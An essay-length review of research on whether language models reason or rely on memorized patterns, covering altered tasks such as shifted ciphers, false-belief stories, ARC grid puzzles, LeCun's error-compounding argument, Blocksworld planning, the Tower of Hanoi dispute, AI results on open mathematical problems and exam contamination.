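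"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle answers, and GPT-4 correctly decoded one such message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is more than 100 times rarer online, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer has the right number of words, and the first four have the right lengths, so GPT-4 had evidently picked up the outline of the message and filled it in with plausible English.

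In a cipher that shifted each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones made of scrambled words. When reversing the order of words in a list, it scored 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test, so ignorance of spelling was not the cause.

McCoy and colleagues claimed that some problems are *harder* for language models than others, and explicitly did not claim that the models cannot solve them. They used plain prompts for most of the experiments, knowing that better ones would raise the scores. Sensitivity to probability does not rule out reasoning, since a person decoding a message letter by letter will also notice a slip more easily in a sentence that makes sense. But GPT-4 also replaced whole phrases, which goes beyond missing a slip.

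McCoy, Yao and colleagues soon ran some of the same tasks on an early version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, a rarer task on which earlier models had done much worse.

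Some of that gap was hidden because both versions were easy for o1. On harder lists, where every word began with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the hidden sentence was less probable.

On the cipher task, o1 was still more accurate when the answer was more probable, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but the gap between its best and worst results was about as large as GPT-4's. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a more specific sign of memorization in GPT-4o, a later model in the GPT-4 class. GPT-4o's accuracy held steady from one letter to the next only with English words and a shift of three, the shift used in the textbook example of a Caesar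 cipher.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

The most widely quoted test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), made much smaller changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school mathematics, into templates and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the 5,000 new versions than on the 100 originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

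*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) challenged this conclusion, partly on statistical grounds. A model that finds a problem hard will probably find most of its 50 versions hard, so 5,000 versions of 100 problems carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated problems. A model might also have been lucky on a few of the originals. Długosz and colleagues reran the test on 20 of the models with a method that lets each of the 100 problems have its own difficulty. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight models.

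They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. When they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. A model that mishandles large numbers has a problem with arithmetic, which is different from copying a remembered solution. Only two models left them with no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

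This is a strong objection to the claim that language models in general cannot reason, but a weaker defense of any particular model. A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a test with 100 templates can easily miss a small one. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and anything newer than the original study, and every model they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their criticism doesn't apply to the results for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues had used 1,000 sums in each base, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 60 points.

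### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about someone who holds a false belief. In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did roughly as well on such tests as a nine-year-old. He argued that either language models now have theory of mind or the tests psychologists have used for decades do not measure it, and he accepted that the models have it.

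Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a closed bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly continued that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. When Ullman made the bag out of transparent plastic, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. When he wrote that Sam cannot read, it gave "chocolate" 98%, although she could no longer understand the label.

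In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. Ullman then had both men leave and return, and asked about Mark. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was in the basket.

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should call it 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the method. My reservation about the evidence is that some of the altered stories are less clear than the originals.

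In the version with see-through containers, for instance, the story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. Ullman found that the error persisted even when John looked carefully around the room, but he didn't report how people did on the same stories.

Ullman also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that a test can be valid for children but not for machines because we know other things about children, including that they have been exposed to far less text. A recorded voice saying "have a nice day" is no evidence of goodwill, though a person saying it might be. This argument would hold even if a model passed every variation of the test, so the kind of evidence Ullman was using could not count against his skepticism. It is a reasonable warning about one test, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to show that a model has the ability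 being tested.

Ullman tested GPT-3.5, so his results do not show what GPT-4 could do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief stories in one large comparison and beat them on irony. It also reports that models like GPT-4 sometimes failed on reworded versions of a harder story about what one person thinks another believes.

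Reasoning models closed most of this gap. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that they failed completely on only two kinds of altered story, which carry the same labels as Ullman's see-through containers and his cat sitting *on* the box. In one such story, a Claude model called the problem a "classic false belief task" and then gave the classic answer, which was wrong. The study attributes the failure to difficulty picturing the scene, but the model's words fit recall at least as well.

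Studies of smaller models suggest that "theory of mind" and "memorized stories" are not the only possible explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which probes could separately read a character's belief and the true state of affairs from a model's activations. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traced how a 14-billion-parameter model reached its answers. One part of the network detected that a representation no longer matched the world, and another retrieved the answer. The first part did the same for out-of-date photographs, which have no beliefs. The model was therefore computing something useful and general rather than specific to minds.

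### The dispute over letter puzzles

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve several kinds of analogy as well as people without any training on them. Their claim drew an objection and then a reply. One kind of analogy used strings of letters. The solver was shown "a b c d" changing to "a b c e" and had to change "i j k l" in the same way. The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

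Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that such puzzles might be in the training data. They wrote less familiar versions by changing the order of the alphabet or making the letters move more than one place. For example, if the alphabet begins q, d, m, x, b, and "q d m" changes to "q d x", then "d m x" should change to "d m b". The new versions use the same idea, but GPT-3 did much worse on them.

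Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and also gave the puzzles to people. They used Wu and colleagues' comprehension check, asking which letter comes before or after another in the made-up alphabet. The models were less accurate on variations that people had no trouble with, as the skeptics had predicted.

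Webb and his co-authors replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They pointed out that finding a letter two places along a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which language models do badly. When they let GPT-4 count by writing and running short programs, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. Without the programs, it did as badly as the critics had found.

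The reply is good, because a program can count positions only after GPT-4 has worked out what to count, so GPT-4 must have grasped the analogy in many of the cases it had failed without a program. But people did not need a computer, and the critics' point about GPT-4 on its own still holds. The failure now looks more like trouble keeping track of a list than an inability to see that two things are alike.

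### Imitation and invention

Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argued in 2023 that language models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which help people imitate and pass on what others have already found out. They distinguished this from discovering something new, which young children do by trying things. Their account predicts that the models will fail on unfamiliar problems, without treating them as defective minds.

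In one experiment, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose between a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. The ruler usually goes with a compass, but only the teapot helps. Children and adults usually chose the useful object, and language models did so less often. In related experiments, young children worked out which blocks set off a machine, while language models had trouble drawing the right conclusion from descriptions of similar evidence.

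On this view, GPT-4 has trouble with base 9 because it is like a library with few books about base 9. However, the comparison understates GPT-4's abilities, since GPT-4 gets better at adding after seeing 16 examples, which a library can't do. The comparison fits reasoning models even less well, because they learn partly by trial and error, which is closer to what Gopnik says children do than to imitation.

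### Grids of colored squares

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1) in 2019 to make recall useless. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private.

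Language models did poorly on ARC for years. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85% on private puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, Chollet and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a different set of 100 puzzles that were not fully public. It scored 76% at a low setting and 88% at a high one. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could do this, called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

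Mitchell's group built a simpler test, described in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023). Its puzzles covered 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and were designed to be easy for people. GPT-4 did far worse than people on them, which Mitchell took as evidence that it lacked robust abstract concepts.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Mitchell, tested three reasoning models on the same puzzles. With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved 77% on its first attempt, compared with 73% for people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60%. o3 had closed the gap that Mitchell had found between GPT-4 and people, at least in its final answers.

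Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each color, and remove the first two. This rule fit the examples only by coincidence, because the color numbers were arbitrary labels. About 27% of o3's correct answers were based on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison is not quite fair, because people worked from pictures and the models from numbers, and about 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

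These odd rules are poor evidence of recall. Gemini drew its rule about shape sizes and color codes from a real pattern in that puzzle's examples, one that people would ignore, and not from memory. The results support Mitchell's doubt that the models use humanlike concepts, but not the claim that they only retrieve stored answers.

The models scored much lower when they had to work from images. o3 solved 6% of the puzzles, or 29% when it could run programs to analyze the picture. In this setting the scores understated what it had grasped, since it stated the intended rule for 40%.

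In 2025 Chollet and colleagues introduced ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC benchmark, and by 2026 AI companies routinely reported results on its versions when they launched models. In preliminary experiments on the first two versions, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had overfitted to the standard way of writing the grids as numbers. If that holds up, a high score partly reflects practice with the format.

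ConceptARC had a similar weakness, because its puzzles had been public since 2023. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It scored 83% on puzzles about centers and 33% on puzzles about counting. Every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles, so a model that solves one grid often fails another that follows the same rule. Mondorf and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which may be more consistent.

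Researchers found that the models internally grouped puzzles by what had to happen to the objects, such as recoloring, removing or moving them, even when the puzzles looked quite different. The models had formed general categories, though not the ones the designers had in mind.

### Whether people stumble too

Doing poorly on altered problems is evidence against reasoning only if a reasoner would do better, and people are the obvious comparison. Wu and colleagues had no human results. They guessed that people would also do worse at first on tasks like base-9 addition but would manage them with enough time. That is plausible, and the letter puzzles support it, since people handled changes that GPT-4 could not.

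*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested everyday reasoning by giving people and language models short problems about cause and effect, then changing a single word so that the right answer changed. People's accuracy was fairly low. They often got the same versions wrong as the models did, and getting one version right did not guarantee getting the other right. The study discusses the possibility that some participants secretly used a chatbot, which would make people and models look more alike than they are.

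If people also do worse on altered problems, a drop in a system's performance on them cannot by itself show that the system doesn't reason. The size of the drop and the kind of problem then matter a great deal. A person may well misjudge a story about a stove when one word changes, but someone who knows the rules of chess is unlikely to resort to guessing because the knights and bishops have swapped places.

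## Planning, long chains of steps and unsolved problems

Most of the altered problems took only a few steps to solve, but LeCun's best-known objection to language models is about long answers. He argued that a model that is nearly always right about the next word will still make a mistake somewhere in a long text, however well its developers train it. He made this argument within days of GPT-4's release, including at a New York debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, which the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness organized on 24 March 2023.

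### Why LeCun thought long answers were doomed

The argument has four premises:

1. A language model produces an answer one token at a time.
2. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
3. These errors are independent of one another.
4. An answer that has left the set of correct answers never gets back.

It follows that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

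P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. Training can make e smaller, but the same problem then appears in longer answers. With e = 0.001, an answer of 500 tokens is right 61% of the time, but one of 5,000 tokens is right less than 1% of the time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

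Errors may persist because a language model learns from text that people wrote. Once it makes a mistake that no person would make, it has to continue a text unlike anything in its training, so it is more likely to go wrong again. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a reader who shared LeCun's worry described playing chess with GPT-4. It made legal and decent moves until deep into the game, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves.

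The algebra is correct, but it says nothing about how large e is, and the third and fourth premises are doubtful.

### Errors that cluster and errors that get fixed

Some tokens matter much more than others. In "the answer is therefore 42", a competent model will hardly go wrong before it reaches the number. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore divides an answer into k key tokens, with error rate e₁, and the rest, with a much lower rate e₂:

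P(correct) = (1 − e₁)ᵏ · (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose 10 of an answer's 500 tokens are key and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, while each of the others has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The whole answer is then right about 90% of the time. This explains why GPT-4 could write a sound essay, but the explanation applies less well to a long calculation, where nearly every token is key.

Errors are also not independent, because ordinary language models are more likely to make mistakes after they have already made some. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers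 then gave models false records of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the models did on later turns, and this happened with bigger models too.

Earlier mistakes in the record did not make reasoning models more error-prone, and these models could carry out far more steps before answering. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, failed at four steps when it had to answer at once. R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from it, managed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

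Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula round. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The formula LeCun used to predict failure also implies that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success from about 69 to about 693.

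The fourth premise, that nothing gets repaired, matters most. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing it with a model in which work that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at each step. If r is that chance and sₙ is the probability that the work is on track after n steps, then

sₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)sₙ + r(1 − sₙ),

and over many steps sₙ settles at r / (r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the work is on track 91% of the time, however long it gets. Only when r is zero does the probability fall to nothing.

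A model that writes out its working can write that a line was wrong and redo it, even though every token still depends on the ones before. LeCun seems to have accepted some of this early on. According to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said in May 2023 that adding a planner or a chain of thought to a language model could solve the problem. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The Harvard slides contain no such qualification.

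*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of the argument, but it still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable for a printed contract, where a wrong clause stays wrong, but not for scratch work, where only the final answer has to be right.

Tools weaken the argument further. A calculator replaces dozens of error-prone tokens with a few reliable ones, and a program that checks answers lets the model discard wrong ones and try again. If a model gets a 100-token answer right 37% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%. Retrying works only where someone can build a reliable checker, which is easy for plans, programs and formal proofs but hard for biographies.

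### Stacking blocks under other names

Kambhampati's group tested planning because a computer can check a plan completely. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 problems from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in AI research. Colored blocks stand on a table or on one another, and the solver must build a particular stack by moving one block at a time. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which become true after it. For example, a hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

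Suppose the red block is on the blue one and the goal is to have blue on red. A valid plan is to lift red off blue, put red on the table, pick up blue and stack it on red. A program called VAL checks a plan one action at a time. It confirms that each action's preconditions hold, applies the action's effects, and compares the final result with the goal. One illegal move makes the whole plan invalid, however plausible it looks.

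The test had 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210, about a third. Asking it to track the state of the blocks step by step raised that only to 214. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 found a valid plan. On a second kind of problem, delivering packages by truck and airplane, GPT-4's best score was 14%.

The researchers then renamed the actions and conditions, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and "on the table" became "planet". The prompt still gave every rule, and the change would not affect an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600. With random strings for names, it solved none. A worked example helped a little, but it never solved more than 9% of the problems.

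Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching patterns rather than reasoning. Their comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because the volunteers saw only the version with ordinary names, and anyone might struggle with renamed instructions such as "feast one object from another". But in a later test, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed problems when the prompt included a translation back into the language of blocks, which made them equivalent to the originals.

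GPT-4 did much better with outside help. The researchers took 50 Blocksworld problems that it had failed, used VAL to point out the faults in each plan, and let the model try again up to 15 times. It solved 41, after fewer than four rounds of feedback on average. With the misleading names it solved only 5 out of 50, so a checker was of little use when GPT-4 rarely came up with a good plan.

### Multiplication and Einstein's puzzle

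*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on tasks that can be made longer without changing the method, including multiplication and a logic puzzle often attributed to Einstein. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). In the logic puzzle, clues such as "the Englishman lives in the red house" determine who lives where and owns what. GPT-4 always solved it for two houses with two attributes each, but solved 10% of puzzles with four houses and four attributes, and none with five of each.

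A schoolchild who can multiply three-digit numbers can usually multiply four-digit ones with more time and paper. To find out why GPT-4 could not, the researchers drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate result. Models usually did single steps correctly but failed to combine them, and early mistakes led to errors in later steps. Correct answers were much more likely than wrong ones to involve partial calculations that appeared in the training data. In one test, 82% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error, which suggests that the model had not derived the answers from its working.

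They also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it was trained on, but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. Training on worked solutions didn't make it generalize to larger problems, and neither did continuing to train it long after its scores had leveled off, which cost the team $90,000.

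Dziri and colleagues added a mathematical argument close to LeCun's. They assumed that a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and recovers from one with probability at most c. They showed that its chance of success on long problems then approaches at most c / (c + ε), which is the same repair formula as before. Their result was pessimistic because they treated recovery as luck and so assumed that c is far smaller than ε. That was a fair assumption about a model that reaches the right number by accident, but not about one that looks for its own mistakes.

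LeCun had a better explanation for the multiplication results in the same Harvard slides. He pointed out that a language model does a fixed amount of computation between input and output. Its number of layers limits how much it can compute before it produces a token, and multiplying large enough numbers takes more. Mathematicians have proved that transformers cannot solve certain problems of this kind in one pass. Quanta Magazine describes a further proof that writing out intermediate steps lets transformers solve harder problems, because it turns one large problem into a sequence of small ones.

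Models still struggle to multiply large numbers without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most now get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right this way, but that five digits are still beyond even the leading models. Models do better with written reasoning, though *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. The training method is an obstacle as well as the architecture. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that standard training left a model below 1% accuracy on multiplication, while a method that gradually teaches it to do the steps internally brought a model to 100%.

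### The same tests with reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had tested it on the 600 Blocksworld problems from their group's larger test collection, *PlanBench* (2022). o1-preview solved 587 with the ordinary names, 317 with the misleading names and 224 with random strings. With similarly plain prompts, no earlier language model they had tested had solved even 5% of the problems with the misleading names.

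o1-preview's score fell to 24% on 110 larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks and required plans of at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems altered to be impossible, it recognized only 27 as such and wrote a full plan for 54. o1-preview cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, and its plans are guaranteed to be correct.

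By late 2025, the short problems were no longer a serious test. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. They checked every plan with VAL and allowed the models no tools. The table includes a newer model they added later and the planning program that did best on the test.

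| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, lost only 6% of its score without the familiar names. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognized a famous puzzle from the structure alone, and it may then have remembered how such puzzles work. But it never recognized four of the eight kinds of puzzle, and it lost only seven problems in total on those. The charge that language models plan by matching familiar names does not fit this result, though it fits GPT-4.1 well.

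One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong and errors were never corrected, the chance of completing such a plan would be about one in 35 million. LeCun's formula can fit this result if its error rate, e, is tiny, but then it no longer gives a reason to think that long answers are hopeless.

Tests of a single model at different settings show that reasoning accounts for much of the improvement. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of 300 logic puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% with no reasoning level set, 2.3% at the low level and 20.7% at the high one. Results on renamed blocks also support this. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 18% after the renaming, even when it wrote out its steps. QwQ-32B, a fairly small reasoning model, did well on both versions but typically wrote 15,000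 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed problem.

AI models still plan unevenly in late 2026, especially on spatial tasks. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about shapes and connections, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 82% of the easy planning tasks, while people completed nearly all of them. The model completed 50% of the planning tasks across all difficulty levels.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers, argued that reasoning models break down beyond a certain level of complexity. Its best-known example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of N disks, each smaller than the one below, has to move from one peg to another. The solver may use a third peg, but can move only one disk at a time and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023.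 The models solved small stacks but began to fail at seven or eight disks.

Critics objected that a full list of moves could exceed the amount of text a model can produce. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The Apple researchers answered the objection about length by pointing out that with eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 moves, long before a model would run out of room.

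The answer is convincing for stacks of that size. The program is also less impressive than it sounds, because it appears in textbooks and a model could have memorized it. But it does show that the models knew the method, so it is hard to describe their wrong moves as a failure to find a plan. Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure to carry out a known plan over many steps, which fits the evidence better. This is still a real weakness, because 40 correct moves are not enough for someone who asked for 255.

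*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises a second objection, that Apple's River Crossing puzzle, about getting a group across a river in a small boat, included versions with no solution. Failing to solve those versions is not evidence about whether a model can reason. Kambhampati's group had counted how often models noticed that its impossible block problems couldn't be solved, and the same count would have been informative here.

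### Problems without a known answer

GPT-4 had scored below the fifth percentile in competitive programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants.

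Olympiad organizers write new problems every year, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. Adam Brown, a Google DeepMind researcher, made this point against LeCun in an exchange that The Decoder reported. A skeptic could answer that the new problems resemble older ones, thousands of which are online with solutions. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about exams.

That answer does not work for open problems, since no solution existed to learn from. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

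More results followed within months. Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that nobody was likely to find it by brute force. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimization. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems.

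The result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, bears most directly on LeCun's argument. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the central idea came from people, but the agents still had to complete a very long argument in which one false step would have ruined the proof.

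LeCun's fourth premise does not hold for the system as a whole when a computer checks its proofs. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, so a model can make thousands of mistakes and still end with a correct result. These results show that anyone who said in 2023 that systems built on language models could only recombine answers they had already seen was wrong.

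### Whether the additions prove the skeptics right

Some skeptics can fairly say that developers succeeded by adding what the skeptics had asked for. In 2023, Kambhampati's group recommended using a language model to generate ideas and a reliable external checker to test them. Dziri and colleagues suggested adding planning modules and methods that let a model refine its answers. Marcus's seventh prediction about GPT-4 was that language models would be only part of the eventual solution. Reasoning models learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, and many now run programs and search the web as they work.

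However, these systems still have a language model at their core. DeepSeek's published method for R1 was to take an ordinary language model and train it further by rewarding correct answers. DeepSeek added no separate planner or explicit store of facts about the world, and R1 still produces one token at a time. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models no tools, so the checker graded the plans but did not help write them.

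These replies are more compatible than they seem, because the skeptics had asked for different things. Kambhampati has the best claim to have been right, since his group said that the GPT-4 of 2023 could not plan reliably by itself, and the later results for GPT-4.1 support that. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models, while admitting that they could only guess how it worked. o1 did behave differently, but R1 showed that further training was enough to produce most of that difference, so "fundamentally different" overstates how much the model itself changed.

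LeCun's case is weaker. He had asked for a major redesign, and in the same slides he advises researchers to abandon generative models and largely give up reinforcement learning, yet reasoning models are generative models trained by reinforcement learning. According to the notes from his 2023 talk, however, a chain of thought would have been enough, which would limit his objection to models that answer without working anything out. This narrower objection was right, as the multiplication results still show, but it did not justify calling the whole approach doomed.

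Kambhampati's group had also insisted that a planner should come with guarantees, and no reasoning model offers any. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 planning problems, and the researchers relied on VAL, a plan validator, to identify the failures.

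## What the exam scores and demonstrations measured

For GPT-4's exams, OpenAI mostly used past papers and published practice tests, which could have been in the model's training data. A test is contaminated if the model has trained on its questions or close copies of them. Researchers who test planning can reduce the risk of contamination by generating new problems. Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI had probably not avoided it. They also argued that even on an uncontaminated exam, a model's score shouldn't be interpreted like a person's, because models solve problems differently from people.

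### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

The clearest evidence of contamination came from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in AI Snake Oil that the software engineer Horace He had pointed out that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be less than one in 180,000.

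Narayanan and Kapoor's own test makes it unlikely that the recent Codeforces problems were simply harder. They tried problems from different times in 2021 and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-4's training data. For difficulty to explain the result, the easy problems would have to have become much harder within that one week, at about the same time as the cutoff.

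When given the title of a Codeforces problem, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized where the problem appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had also memorized solutions, or at least enough of each one to fill in the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that none of this affects OpenAI's published Codeforces rating. OpenAI had used ten recent contests and given the model ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests. For most of the other exams, Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to separate old questions from new ones, so they could not repeat their experiment.

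### How OpenAI looked for copies

OpenAI searched its training data for the exam questions. A program removed all spaces and symbols from each question, then picked three 50-character strings at random and looked for them in the training text. If it found any of them, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. OpenAI then recalculated the exam score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

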